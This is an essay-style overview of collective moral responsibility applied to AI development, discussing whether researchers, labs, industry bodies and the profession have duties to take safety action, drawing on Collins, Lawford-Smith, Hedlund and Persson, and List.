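# Collective moral responsibility of AI researchers and labs for safety

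## What it means for a group to have a duty

Collective moral responsibility is responsibility that belongs to a group, as distinct from the responsibility of its individual members. Philosophers have discussed it mainly in connection with wars, corporate wrongdoing, world poverty and climate change. It also bears on artificial intelligence (AI), because some of the steps that would lower the risk of serious harm from AI are beyond any one person or company. Safety action, meaning any step that would lower this risk, includes testing a system, delaying its release, reporting a danger and slowing development. Labs, the companies and institutes that develop advanced AI systems, can take some of these steps alone, but others may work only if several labs take them together.

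A hypothetical researcher at one lab thinks that development of the most capable systems should slow down until testing catches up. She cannot bring this about, because if she resigns, a colleague will take over her work, and if she persuades her whole team to stop, rival labs will carry on. She knows that many researchers elsewhere agree with her, but she and they have no organization that spans the labs, no meeting where they can vote, and nobody who can speak for them.

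Her position raises three questions. Does anyone have a duty to bring about this slowdown, or would it merely be good if it happened? If someone does, is it the researcher, her lab, all the labs, or researchers everywhere? And if the people who could bring it about are not organised, must they organise? A theory of groups cannot answer all of this. Collins (2019) says in *The Tripartite Model* that her account identifies which groups can have duties, and that showing a particular duty to be real takes a separate moral argument. Even if we assume for now that the researcher is right about the slowdown, it is hard to find anyone who has a duty to bring it about.

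### Duty and blame

A duty, or obligation, is something that a person or group morally must do. It is weightier than a reason, which can be trivial. Collins remarks, for example, that she has some reason to eat your car, since it contains iron. A duty should settle what one does unless something weightier overrides it, and even then regret or an apology is appropriate.

A person has forward-looking responsibility when it falls to her to make sure that something does or does not happen. She has backward-looking responsibility when she is open to blame or praise for what has already happened. A lab assigns forward-looking responsibility when it decides who must check a new system before release. If an accident follows, an inquiry into whose fault it was concerns backward-looking responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) adds that forward-looking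 responsibility usually leaves its holder some freedom in how to meet it, and that it need not fall on whoever caused the trouble. Sometimes the person who did the damage cannot repair it but someone else can.

Collins argues that someone can breach a duty without deserving blame. Suppose I pour poison into a friend's glass, reasonably believing it to be gin. I have breached a duty not to poison him, and I ought to apologise, but nobody should blame me. Shares of duty and shares of blame may also differ within a group. A member's share of the blame for what the group did plausibly depends on what she contributed to it, while her share of a duty might depend on how much power she has in the group. An engineer who wrote a good part of a dangerous system could therefore bear more of the blame than a board member who wrote none of it, even though the board member had more of the duty.

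The researcher's question about what she must do is forward-looking, so she cannot answer it by working out whether anyone could fairly blame her later.

### Duties that divide and duties that do not

Suppose ten people each owe £500 in tax. Saying that the group owes £5,000 is only shorthand for ten separate debts. Each person can pay without knowing what the others do, and the nine who have paid have met their duty even if the tenth never pays. Now suppose that a beam has fallen on someone and that it takes ten people to lift it. It makes sense to tell all ten, "You must lift that beam." This duty does not divide into ten smaller duties of the same sort, because nobody can lift a tenth of the beam alone.

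A similar case in Lawford-Smith's *What 'We'?* (2015) helps show what each of the ten owes. You and two friends come across a broken-down car that will move only if all three of you push. Your friends detest the driver, so they sit by the road. You can't then have a duty to push alone, because it would have no effect. At most, you have a conditional duty to push if the others push or signal that they are willing to.

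But people can all fulfill their conditional duties while the group does nothing. If each of the ten people at the beam has a duty to lift only if the others lift, and all ten stand still, none of them has violated her duty. *Distributing Collective Obligation* (Aas 2015) partly addresses this problem by excusing a person only if she reasonably doubts that the others will do their part and stands ready to act in case they do.

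A duty can divide among the members of a group even when the task needs all of them. Lawford-Smith imagines a supermarket that will stop using plastic bags only if not one customer complains. Here "the customers should not complain" means that each of them should not complain, and a customer who keeps quiet has done everything anyone could ask of her, whatever the rest do. Duties also divide where every contribution adds something. When a charity asks "the global community" for a sum to buy mosquito nets, each donation buys more nets, so the appeal amounts to asking each person to give. The useful test is whether a member can do something worth doing without waiting for the others, as she can with the nets but not with the beam or the car.

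Safety measures take both forms. A lab that tests its own system before release lowers the risk from that system even if its rivals test nothing, and a researcher who finds a danger can report it without anyone else's agreement. Slowing development across the whole field seems more like the beam, at least if a pause at one lab merely lets another take the lead. If each pause added a little time regardless, it would be more like the mosquito nets. Which of these is true is an empirical question about the field, and it matters because the puzzle that follows arises only for duties of the beam kind.

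### The puzzle

Suppose that the slowdown is of the beam kind. Four claims, each of them plausible taken alone, then lead somewhere awkward.

1. Only something able to decide and act can have a duty. Philosophers call this the agency principle.
2. A duty requires the ability to fulfil it, or in the usual slogan, "ought implies can".
3. No individual can do what only a group can do, and only a group can slow development across the labs.
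4. An unorganised group is not an agent. To be organised, a group needs a decision procedure, that is, an accepted way of turning its members' views into one decision that counts as the group's own. Researchers across the labs have none.

No individual has a duty to slow the field, because a duty requires ability and no individual is able to slow it. Researchers across the labs do not have this duty as a group either, because only agents have duties and the group is not an agent. There is no other candidate, so it seems that nobody has a duty to slow the field, even if every researcher agrees that it ought to slow down.

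A lab can have duties because it can make decisions, but rival labs have no procedure for making decisions together. If no single lab can slow the field, labs are in much the same position relative to one another as researchers are.

Small emergencies make the conclusion hard to accept. Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, describes five strangers who see a car crash. The driver will die without immediate help, and none of the five can save him alone. They can save him together if two secure the site, one calls the police and an ambulance, and two pull him out and give first aid. The five have no rules or formal structure, so if they all walked on, the four claims would imply that nobody had a duty to save the driver, which few of us would believe.

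### How firm the claims are

In "ought implies can", "can" must mean more than bare possibility. In Lawford-Smith's example, a student misses a protest because her flatmate has locked her in the bathroom. She is excused because she had no opportunity to go, even though her being there was consistent with the laws of nature. Wringe's *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'* adds that the excuse fails if the door is so flimsy that she could easily knock it down.

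The agency principle is harder to defend than it looks, because Lawford-Smith's derivation of it from "ought implies can" depends on a disputed sense of "can". On her view, being able to do something roughly means being likely to succeed if one tries, and it is hard to say what it would mean for an uncoordinated crowd to try. Wringe replies that several people can lift a heavy rock together if each puts in enough effort, though none can lift it alone, and that we need not say they have become a new agent that can make decisions. If that is a proper sense of "can", then ability does not require agency, and the derivation fails.

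Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, concedes the point about ability and defends the principle on other grounds, at least for large groups. She allows that a mob can storm a parliament even though no member can do so alone. But she argues that duties exist to guide action through decisions. We address demands and advice only to things that can take them into account when deciding, which is why we make no demands of volcanoes or infants. An unorganised group makes no decisions beyond those of its members, so it cannot have duties. This is the stronger of the two arguments because the rock example does not undermine it. Its weakness is that the group's members can hear the demand and make decisions in response.

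### Ways out

Each of the main answers gives up something different.

Some philosophers reject the agency principle outright, a position that goes back to Virginia Held's 1970 paper on bystanders who fail to stop a killing. *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (Wringe, 2010) distinguishes between who has a duty and who it is addressed to. On this view, a duty must be addressed to individuals because they can act on it, but it may still belong to the group.

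Schwenkenbecher keeps all four claims but denies the puzzle's assumption that every duty has a single holder, whether a person or a group agent. The five strangers have what she calls a joint duty, which they hold together. None of them holds it alone, and there is no sixth entity that holds it. She compares them to two people dancing. Neither can perform the dance alone, yet nobody thinks the pair becomes a new agent. Because the five can save the driver together, their duty also satisfies "ought implies can".

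A third answer is that the people concerned are more organised than they seem. Being organised may not take much, since Collins says that three friends at a beach who talk until they agree on lunch are a group with a decision procedure. Alternatively, an existing organised group, such as a company or a government, may be able to do what the scattered individuals cannot.

The remaining answer accepts the four claims and their conclusion but changes what people owe. No one has a duty to slow the field, but each person may have a duty to help create a body that could, which Collins calls a collectivisation duty. Lawford-Smith takes this view, and thinks individuals should also become readier to notice what others are doing and fit in with it. She objects to assigning duties to unorganised groups partly for a practical reason, which is that a member of the AI community who is told "the AI community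 must slow down" still wouldn't know what to do.

Hardly anyone in this debate avoids the problem by rejecting the principle that "ought implies can". Wringe notes that some philosophers doubt it, but he assumes it is true in his argument.

### From five strangers to a whole field

Most of the examples in this debate are much smaller than the case of AI researchers. *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, by Blomberg and Petersson, describes two neighbours who arrive at a burning building with one child in one room and two in another. They can save someone only if both head for the same room, and they have no chance to talk. Blomberg and Petersson think the neighbours have a duty together to save the two children, because each is able to ask "What ought we to do?" and not just "What ought I to do?". But they point out that each neighbour knows who the other is and that both contributions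 are needed, that no other emergency competes for their attention, and that once they have picked a room the rest is obvious. They doubt that conclusions from such simple cases carry over to large and messy ones.

Collins raises the same worry about joint duties. If a giant loudspeaker in the sky ordered humanity to halt climate change, any one listener would feel she was being told to do more than she could. Schwenkenbecher largely agrees about humanity as a whole, because its members have little chance of acting together. She thinks how far a joint duty can extend depends on the circumstances and cannot be settled in theory.

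AI researchers fall somewhere between the strangers at the crash and the whole of humanity. Unlike most people, they can identify and write to one another, but they do not all share a goal, and they work for competitors. Whether they are similar enough to the five strangers to have a duty as a group is therefore partly an empirical question.

*The Tripartite Model* starts from whether a group has a decision procedure. Someone with a real case in front of her has to start further back, because there may be no duty at all, or one that a single person or lab can fulfil. The questions then come in this order:

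1. What safety action does the situation call for, and does anyone owe it?
2. Can one person or one lab take it, whatever the others do?
3. If not, can some existing organised group take it?
4. If there is no such group, can the people or labs concerned act together anyway, and do they owe it together?
5. If they cannot, must they form a body that can decide?
6. What does each of them owe in the meantime?

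## Why AI developers might owe safety action

Even if AI development ought to be safer, developers are not necessarily the ones who must make it so. Governments, investors and customers could also act, and many of them have more power than a junior engineer. A claim that the duty falls on developers therefore needs a reason. Most of the reasons in the literature come from older debates about scientists, engineers and climate change. The reasons concern what developers can do, where they happen to be, what they know, what they have helped to cause, what they gain, and the profession they belong to.

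### Six possible grounds

Capacity is the ability to change the outcome. In *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation*, Hedlund (2022) treats it as a condition of any forward-looking duty, in line with "ought implies can". But she points out that capacity rarely settles who has the duty, because several candidates may have it. An executive can hold back a release, an engineer can add a check to her own code, and a government can forbid both of them to proceed without testing. Hedlund also allows that someone less capable may fairly take on the duty if acting would be too great a burden for the most capable person or company.

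Being in a position to help can give someone a duty to act. A passer-by who sees somebody fall has a duty to help that a better first-aider across town does not have. In a lab, the safety researcher who sees an alarming test result is like the passer-by, while an academic who would understand the result just as well may never see it. Assigning duties this way can be unfair, because the safety researcher bears the burden even though she may have done nothing to cause the danger and may have taken the job to reduce it. One reply, which Hedlund takes from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, is that people who take part in a social structure contribute to what it produces, and that solidarity is a reason to help in any case. This makes position look like a less arbitrary basis for duty, but it also extends the duty to many people who are not developers.

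Of the possible grounds for a duty to act on safety, special knowledge applies most specifically to experts. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists must weigh what would happen if their claims turned out to be wrong, because nobody else can do it as well. On this view, anyone who says that the risk of a catastrophe is low should be very sure first. Many philosophers of science have instead wanted to keep moral considerations out of scientific work. If Douglas is right, the duty falls more clearly on safety researchers and academics than on executives, who may not understand the systems they sell. But an academic with no access to a lab's models may be unable to remove a danger she knows about, and may owe little more than a warning. If only knowledge creates the duty, an executive can escape it by not asking about the risks, unless she has a duty to find out.

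One reason AI developers might owe safety action is that they contributed to the risk, much as the "polluter pays" principle holds polluters responsible for their pollution. This applies to labs, to the engineers who built their systems, and to academics whose published methods went into them. Applying it requires working out how much each contributed to something that thousands of people made. It also suits repair better than prevention, because a polluter has already polluted, while much of the worry about advanced AI concerns harm that has not happened yet, possibly from systems that nobody has built. We can still say that people who create a risk owe something for creating it, but then a safety researcher who has only made systems safer would owe nothing on this ground, even if she were the only person who could prevent an accident.

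If people owe safety action because they benefit from AI, the duty falls on executives, shareholders and well-paid staff, but also on everyone who finds the products useful. Hedlund notes that past benefits are hard to estimate and future ones harder. Benefiting also seems a better reason to pay for safety work than to carry it out. A shareholder, for example, may owe money towards testing but would usually be the wrong person to run the tests.

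The last ground is professional role. A person who chooses a profession takes on its rules and values, and professions such as nursing have exclusive powers that come with shared duties. AI development fits this pattern awkwardly, since nobody needs a licence to train a model. Developers also don't always see safety as part of the job. In the 2020 interview study *This is Just a Prototype*, developers felt most responsible for tasks such as fixing bugs and meeting project goals. They had ethical concerns but thought them irrelevant while they were building the product. They may still have had duties they did not feel. A lab can make responsibility clearer by giving someone a definite task. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, separates the duty of care for such a task from liability for one's actions and from the obligation to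 justify them. She observes that discussion of AI has concentrated on liability and justification.

An executive at a leading lab and the lab itself both meet nearly all of these conditions. The cases lower down are more mixed, partly because different grounds support different duties. People who know about a risk have a reason to warn others, those who benefit have a reason to pay, and those whose position lets them see problems have a reason to act on them. So an engineer, an academic and a shareholder could each owe something different towards safety.

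### A duty of the whole profession?

In *Expert responsibility in AI development* (2022), Hedlund and Persson argue that AI experts as a group have a duty to steer AI towards safety and democracy. By "AI experts" they mean people with first-hand knowledge of the technology: researchers, including mathematicians and cognitive scientists, as well as developers, designers, programmers and engineers. They exclude people who study only the social or ethical side of AI. They define safety as the survival of human beings and other sentient life, and democracy as a system in which citizens have equal rights and a real chance to decide common matters. They choose these two values because people in the future may care about different things than we do, and can pursue those things only if they exist and have a say.

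Hedlund and Persson think experts owe more than other people because of their capacity and position. Experts understand the technology, and many of them either build it or advise the officials who regulate it. This also affects how much they must foresee. Hedlund and Persson think that even when the technology works exactly as intended, experts must avoid both recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) and negligence (taking one unknowingly when they should have known).

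Their main example is the algorithm that chooses what people see on a social media platform. To keep users on the site so that the company can sell advertisements, it shows them more of what they already like. Even when it works as intended, users see fewer opposing opinions, may come to believe that everybody agrees with them, and may grow less tolerant of those who do not. The programmer is responsible for the direct effect of her code, which is that people stay longer, but it is less clear that she must prevent the damage to public debate. She may be one of many programmers, perhaps a freelancer contracted for one piece of the system, and her boss decides what the code is for. Hedlund and Persson think it could be unreasonable to expect her to see the whole picture.

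They therefore turn to the group and conclude that AI experts are responsible "as a professional collective", to some extent, for the effects they could foresee. They limit this responsibility partly because companies, investors, policy-makers and users also shape AI.

The argument depends on what a profession knows as a group. Hedlund and Persson use the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's definition, which says that a group knows whatever would become known if all its members effectively shared what they know. Since the field is large and growing, they think AI experts together can probably foresee the harms.

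But because of the "if" in van de Poel's definition, a profession can count as knowing about a danger that none of its members knows about. Suppose an engineer at one company knows that a model makes mistakes about drug doses in long conversations, and a researcher at another company knows that hospitals plan to use the model for such conversations. Together these facts reveal a danger, but neither person can see it or has any reason to ask the other.

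For experts to share what they know, they need to be free to speak, and somebody has to combine what they say. Journals and conferences do this reasonably well for published work, but not for what labs keep confidential, which may include the most important findings. The growth of the field does not solve the problem, because a larger profession has more knowledge to share and more people who need to receive it.

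The argument is stronger for a single lab. Its managers can require staff to report what they find and can appoint someone to read the reports, so the lab has a poor excuse if it misses a danger that its staff could have pieced together. Hedlund and Persson's real cases also involve a company and an individual rather than a profession. Twitter commissioned a study of its ranking algorithm and published the finding that it amplified political content, more on the right than on the left. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, testified in 2021 that Facebook knew its recommendations were doing harm and hid the fact.

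If a profession has no means of sharing knowledge, its members must build those means before it can foresee many dangers. That may be a reason to build them, but it does not show that the profession already has the foresight its duty is supposed to rest on. Even with that foresight, the profession could have a duty only if it were the kind of group that can have duties.

### Does the duty give experts too much power?

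In *The future of AI in our hands?*, Persson and Hedlund (2021) imagine an annual meeting that makes a board responsible for the organisation's finances but forbids the board to make financial decisions. They say this would be immoral and irrational, because people need influence that matches their responsibility. The same reasoning raises a democratic worry, because if AI experts are responsible for the direction of AI, they seem entitled to a say in it that other people lack.

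Most of the 2021 paper concerns ordinary citizens and consumers. It borrows five principles from the debate over how to share duties on climate change: effectiveness, equality, desert, need and ability. Effectiveness favours those who can achieve the most, so it puts large companies, international organisations and the governments of rich countries ahead of most individuals. Equality could mean equal shares of responsibility, or whatever division makes the risks and benefits of AI more equal. Persson and Hedlund think that a greater role for groups that now have little say would probably serve both aims. Ability matters whichever principle one prefers, but they stress that it can change. If fairness requires more people to take part, and some of them lack the knowledge, society must help them acquire it. Developers may therefore owe more now because they can do more, but this does not justify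 excluding everyone else.

The worry is most serious when experts build values into the technology itself, an approach called "ethics by design". Hedlund traced this idea through the European Union's early work on AI regulation. The European Commission wanted to give each obligation to whoever could best deal with the risk, which during development means the developers. But the values chosen for an AI system affect many people who had no part in the choice, and developers are not representative of those people. Hedlund cites a 2021 survey in which 91.7 per cent of software developers were men. She also notes that a few big companies dominate the market, and that people from the AI industry dominated the expert group that advised the Commission.

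Hedlund and Persson agree that experts should not settle these values, whether individually or as a profession, because being able to make a difference does not give anyone the right to choose which difference to make. They argue that experts should above all inform people, by explaining how the technology works and warning officials and the public about side effects, so that others can decide democratically.

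This is a good answer for many purposes, though experts keep some power because they still choose which facts to present. It helps less when a lab has to decide whether to release a model next week. If the lab releases it without telling anyone about the risks, it has also made a decision on everyone's behalf. The democratic worry is therefore a reason for developers to prefer steps that leave other people better able to decide, such as publishing test results, and not a reason to do less about safety. A slowdown that labs argued for in public would be easier to defend than one they arranged in private.

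### What experts say

For *Distribution of responsibility for AI development* (2025), Hedlund and Persson interviewed experts with influence over AI at research institutions, private companies, think tanks, consultancies, parliaments and non-governmental organisations. The interviewees disagreed about how to distribute responsibility, but influence emerged as an important basis for assigning it. Several thought about responsibility in terms of the concrete measures it would involve. Interviews like these show how people reason about the question, but not how common each view is.

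Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected views on a larger scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Between September and November 2025, they ran a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they scored seven types of actor from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible").

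Experts gave developers of general-purpose AI systems median scores of 4 to 5 on nearly all 24 risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 to 5 on most of them. Members of the public affected by AI mostly scored 2 to 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. One expert explained the high scores by saying that developers choose a model's design and so directly affect what it produces. Another compared developers to social media platforms, which are a better place to tackle false information than the individuals who share it.

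We should be careful about treating these scores as a finding about duty, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked for a single score. An expert who gave developers a 5 might have meant that they ought to fix the problem, that they can, or that they cause it. The scores also concern general-purpose developers as a type, so we can't tell from them whether each lab owes something separately, as with the mosquito nets, or the labs owe something together, as with the beam. And since people could put themselves forward for the study, the panel may have been more worried about AI than experts in general.

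A better survey would remove some of these problems, but it could not settle who has a duty. An expert on cyberattacks is not necessarily an authority on moral obligation. Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreement over responsibility as largely normative, meaning that it is about values and more data would not resolve it. Opinions can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with duty. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* reports a 2025 experiment in which participants, most of whom had little experience of AI, gave the company an average responsibility score of 70, compared with 49 for the AI and 43 for the patients. These judgements depended partly on wording, which surely doesn't affect a company's actual duties.

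The experts' views are still useful evidence about the facts. If they are right that developers control the important design choices, developers have the capacity and position that a duty would require.

### When nobody is sure what would help

A developer could accept all this and still not know what to do, because experts disagree about what makes AI safer and even about which danger is most pressing. When Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to pick the three most concerning risks, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 per cent of the lists. The experts thought "pragmatic" measures would reduce every risk. For dangerous AI capabilities, their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe (such as more than a million deaths) within five years fell from about 22 to 12 per cent when they assumed such measures. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify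 the measures or ask which would work, so the experts may have had different ones in mind.

Some measures may also reduce one risk while increasing another. If only a few careful companies had the most capable models, criminals might find those models harder to misuse, but the companies would become very powerful, and concentrated power was the experts' second most common concern. The slowdown the researcher wants could backfire if only the more careful labs took part. It is hard to see how anyone could have a duty to take a step when nobody knows whether it would help.

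I think this objection works against some duties. AI's danger does not by itself show that labs owe a slowdown, and anyone who thinks they do must explain why this particular slowdown would probably make things safer. But the labs could still owe something else. A doctor who does not yet know what is wrong with a patient has no duty to prescribe any particular drug, but she does have a duty to examine him and not to assure him that he is well.

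Hedlund and Persson say that experts must make a reasonable effort to foresee harm, even when neither the law nor their managers require it. AI developers can have similar duties. They can also report what they find and be honest about how much they don't know. On Douglas's view, the worse the consequences of a mistake, the more evidence a lab needs before it calls a model safe. Developers can do all of this without agreeing on which risk is the worst.

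Uncertainty is also a reason to prefer reversible steps. If a lab delays a release and the delay turns out to be unnecessary, it can still release the model later, though it may have lost money or customers. But a lab cannot take back a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) once it has published them, even if the model turns out to be dangerous.

"We need more research" could become an excuse for inaction. A doctor who kept ordering tests while her patient got worse would be failing him. A lab waiting for better evidence should therefore decide, before testing, which results would make it hold the model back.

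## Which AI groups can decide and act as one

A lab can decide, before testing a model, which results would make it hold the model back, and that decision will bind employees who disagree. Researchers across the field cannot make such a decision as a group, because nobody can make it on their behalf. If only something able to decide and act can have a duty, then a lab can have one but the field's researchers as a group cannot. To apply this test to a safety team, an industry body or a profession, we need a more exact idea of what it takes for a group to decide.

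### Tests for group agency

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who holds which position and rules for when a decision by those people counts as the corporation's own. If a lab's rules give release decisions to a review board, and the board votes to withhold a model, then the lab has decided to withhold it. An engineer who tells a friend that the model is unsafe has only given her opinion. French concluded that companies have intentions of their own and are moral persons.

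Critics replied that a company's official structure often differs from how it makes decisions. This matters when judging a lab, because a review board decides nothing if the chief executive routinely ignores it. But such a lab may still have a decision procedure, namely that the chief executive decides.

Christian List and Philip Pettit's conditions are more general. As List explains in *Group Responsibility* (2019), an agent has beliefs and goals, and acts on its goals in light of its beliefs. A thermostat only just qualifies, since it registers the temperature, has a target and turns the heating on or off. A moral agent must also be able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and be guided by those judgements. To be responsible for a choice, it also needs access to the relevant information and enough freedom and control.

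A lab can easily meet the basic conditions. It forms a judgement when it accepts a test report, it has aims such as making a profit, and it acts when it releases a model. It can weigh moral reasons if someone at the lab can raise them and its decision procedure lets them change the outcome. List sees no reason why a company could not work like this, but whether a particular company does depends on how it is designed.

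List defends group agency on the grounds that social scientists cannot explain what companies and states do without treating them as agents, and that we normally accept as real whatever our best explanations require. This gives some support to group agency, but a sceptic can still call it a metaphor or a convenient simplification, and say that "the lab believes the model is safe" just means that most people there believe it. A small voting puzzle makes the sceptic's view harder to defend.

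### Three reviewers

Suppose a lab's policy is to withhold a model if it is dangerous and its safeguards fail, and otherwise to release it. Three reviewers examine a model and reach these views:

| | Is it dangerous? | Do the safeguards fail? | Should the lab withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

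If the lab asks the reviewers only whether to withhold the model, they vote two to one to release it. If it asks them about danger and safeguards separately and then applies its policy, it withholds the model, because each answer passes by two to one. The results differ even though no reviewer has changed her mind, because reviewers 1 and 2 make up the majority on danger, reviewers 1 and 3 make up the majority on safeguards, and only reviewer 1 belongs to both.

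If the lab followed the majority on every question, it would hold that the model is dangerous, that the model's safeguards fail, that the lab withholds all such models, and that it should release this one. It could not coherently explain that decision to its staff or a regulator. List points out that, in general, a group that votes on several logically connected questions cannot always follow the majority on each of them and stay consistent. To stay consistent, it must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. In this example, the lab's view is that it should withhold the model, even though most of the reviewers disagree, so "the lab thinks" cannot be shorthand for "most of the reviewers think".

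List's example is a court that must answer three questions, and an AI version is more worrying. Suppose a lab's policy is to release a model only if it has passed its tests, its safeguards work and monitoring is in place. Each of three reviewers thinks exactly one condition is unmet, but each has a different one in mind, so all three would withhold the model. Yet every condition gets two votes out of three, so a lab that decides by premises releases it.

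If an accident follows, none of the reviewers can be blamed for having supported the release. List thinks a group can be responsible in such a case even when its members' shares of responsibility don't add up to the whole. Individuals may still be responsible for carrying out the group's decisions, authorising them or designing its procedures. Here, whoever chose to have the reviewers vote on the separate conditions significantly affected the outcome, perhaps without ever seeing the model.

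The example does not prove that the reviewers form an agent, because a coin toss could also produce a result nobody wanted, without any judgement being made. But if the lab also keeps its judgements consistent, revises them when new evidence comes in and acts on them, the sceptic has little reason to call its agency a metaphor.

### Collectives, coalitions and combinations

*The Tripartite Model* divides all groups into collectives, coalitions and combinations. Collectives are organised. Coalitions and combinations are both unorganised, but the members of a coalition share a goal.

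Collins sets three conditions for a collective. Members must accept, at least tacitly, that the group's decisions normally settle what they do. The group's decision procedure must draw on what members say and do, but work differently from any member's own way of deciding. Carrying out the decisions must involve actions by members that also count as the group's. For example, a biology teacher who does not believe in evolution may still teach it because the state put it in the curriculum. The teaching is her own action, but we cannot explain it without mentioning the state. An engineer who publishes a model that she would have withheld if the choice were hers is in much the same position.

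These conditions are easy to meet, and Collins thinks that even companies fixing prices together could form a collective. In a review of *Group Duties*, Collins's book setting out the model, Gendreau (2020) explains that one leader can make all the decisions, as long as the others could leave and she decides as leader, not for her own benefit. A lab run by its founder alone would therefore qualify if it met both requirements.

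Gendreau doubts it is clear how much members must know before they count as committed to a procedure. She imagines a leader who sincerely wants what is best for the group but decides by rolling dice. A member who would leave on learning this has hardly accepted the procedure. Many employees may know just as little about how their lab decides on releases. Their ignorance seems to cast more doubt on what they owe as members than on whether the lab can decide.

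Members of a coalition openly share a goal and are ready to respond to one another in pursuing it, but they have no procedure for making decisions as a group. Environmentalists are an example, and they need not all know one another. The goal must be exactly the same for every member. Two tennis players share the goal of playing, but not the goal of winning, because each wants a different person to win. Similarly, rival labs that each want to be first to build a more capable system do not share a goal, and neither do labs that each care only about the safety of their own models. Labs could become a coalition if each wanted AI to be safe no matter who built it and was ready to work with the others on that.

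Any other set of agents, such as the people in a pub, is a combination. Groups can change from one kind to another. A protest movement may begin as a combination, become a coalition and later set up a committee that can decide for it. It is often impossible to say exactly when each change happened.

### Sorting the AI groups

A single lab is a collective because it has managers or a board who can decide for it, and employees who carry out the decisions as part of their jobs. Collins and Lawford-Smith, in *Collectives' and individuals' obligations*, argue that collectives can have every kind of duty to act that individuals have, including duties to keep promises. So if a lab has promised to test its models before releasing them, it is plausibly still obliged to do so after the people who made the promise have left.

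A safety team inside the lab can also be a collective, as long as it has some way of settling on a position, even if this only means talking until everyone agrees. One collective can be a member of another, as the House of Commons is a member of the United Kingdom. But the team may be able to decide that a model is too dangerous without being able to decide that the lab will withhold it. It can then have a duty to warn the lab, but not a duty to withhold the model unless the lab has given it a veto.

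The same distinction applies to an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies. A body with a board that can decide in its name is a collective, and it can have a duty to do things within its power, such as publishing good methods for testing models. But being a collective does not give it authority over its members. In *The Tripartite Model*, Collins observes that the United Nations, though highly organised, has no authority to require its member states to bring peace to Syria. An industry body that can issue guidance but cannot stop a release is in a similar position. The duties such a body can have depend on what the companies have agreed to accept from it, as well as on whether it has a board.

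The signatories of an open letter are harder to classify. They have publicly declared a common aim, and if they are also ready to act on it together, they are a coalition. If they signed and thought no more about it, they are only a combination. Either way, signing commits them to a text but gives them no way to decide together what to do if, say, a lab ignores it. The organisers may well be a collective, but they can't decide for everyone who signed.

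AI researchers as a profession look like a combination, at least where safety is concerned. They share skills and interests, but Collins notes that bankers do too, and each banker may want only her own bank to survive. Researchers might form a coalition around some other goal. Collins says that Isaac Newton and Stephen Hawking, who lived centuries apart, belong to a coalition whose goal is scientific discovery. Many AI researchers could belong to it too, but that would not give the profession a shared goal of making AI safer. A professional association can be a collective, but it is distinct from the profession, just as the British Conservative Party is distinct from conservatives in general.

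The "AI safety community", meaning roughly the people and organisations who work to prevent catastrophes from AI, is closest to a coalition, though this depends on how we describe its goal. Nearly all its members want to avoid a catastrophe, but some try to make advanced systems safe while others want to ban them.

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred treat this community as something close to a single agent whose parts almost perfectly follow one strategy. They know this is an idealisation, but they think working out the best thing for everyone to do together is a useful step towards the harder question of what each person should do when many others will not cooperate.

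Sterri and Skjelbred's own proposal shows how much the idealisation leaves out. They want to use public anger about job losses to win a ban on research into advanced AI, and they suggest that some members of the community could speed up automation while others build alliances with workers. Whether or not this would be right, somebody would have to assign the roles. They leave open whether the community could coordinate in this way without the plan becoming public and defeating itself. Unlike a single agent, the community cannot simply adopt the plan, because nobody can decide for all its members.

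### Research teams and special roles

Philosophers of science often write about either "the responsible scientist" or "the scientific community". Politi (2024) argues in *The Collective Responsibilities of Science* that science's responsibilities fall mainly on research groups. Scientists must produce reliable knowledge and direct their work towards what society needs, and one person may not have the time or skill to do both. Explaining research to the public, for instance, takes time away from the research and usually earns little credit. A group can meet both responsibilities by dividing the tasks among its members.

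Politi builds partly on the philosopher Kristina Rolin's view that a scientific community can be responsible without all its members having the same duties. In her example, everyone on a beach has a general duty to help a drowning swimmer, but the lifeguard has a special duty to do it because people would get in each other's way if they all jumped in. Similarly, a scientist with close ties to another field may have a special duty to contribute to that field's debates, even though their own field will hardly reward them for it.

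Politi agrees that not everyone has to do everything, but he thinks Rolin leaves out how people get these roles. A lifeguard has training and an official post. But a scientist with a large online following may have a close relationship with the public and still be a poor choice to speak for her colleagues, because she might present the evidence badly or use it to promote herself. Politi also worries that special roles give a few people too much responsibility and the rest too little. He criticises research groups that hire an ethicist to "look after the ethics part" and then carry on as before.

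To fix this, he borrows Collins's idea of membership duties. Someone without a special role may only need to check that the person who has it is doing the job, and to act if she isn't. In an AI lab, an engineer doesn't have to run the safety review herself, but she shouldn't assume it happened just because the lab has a head of safety. Politi suggests that research groups write policies that set out these duties, including those of junior members, who may have little power to speak up.

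Politi's account needs some adjustment for AI companies, because he mainly has in mind research teams with a lead scientist who can settle much of what the team does. In a company, the people who train a model may have no say over its release, so the duty to withhold it would belong to the company, not the team. Politi also admits that a whole scientific specialty is much harder to organise, because it has many members who live far apart. He suggests that it might start with a shared constitution setting out how members should behave. This could help identify people who break the rules, but it would not by itself let the specialty make a new decision, such as whether to slow down.

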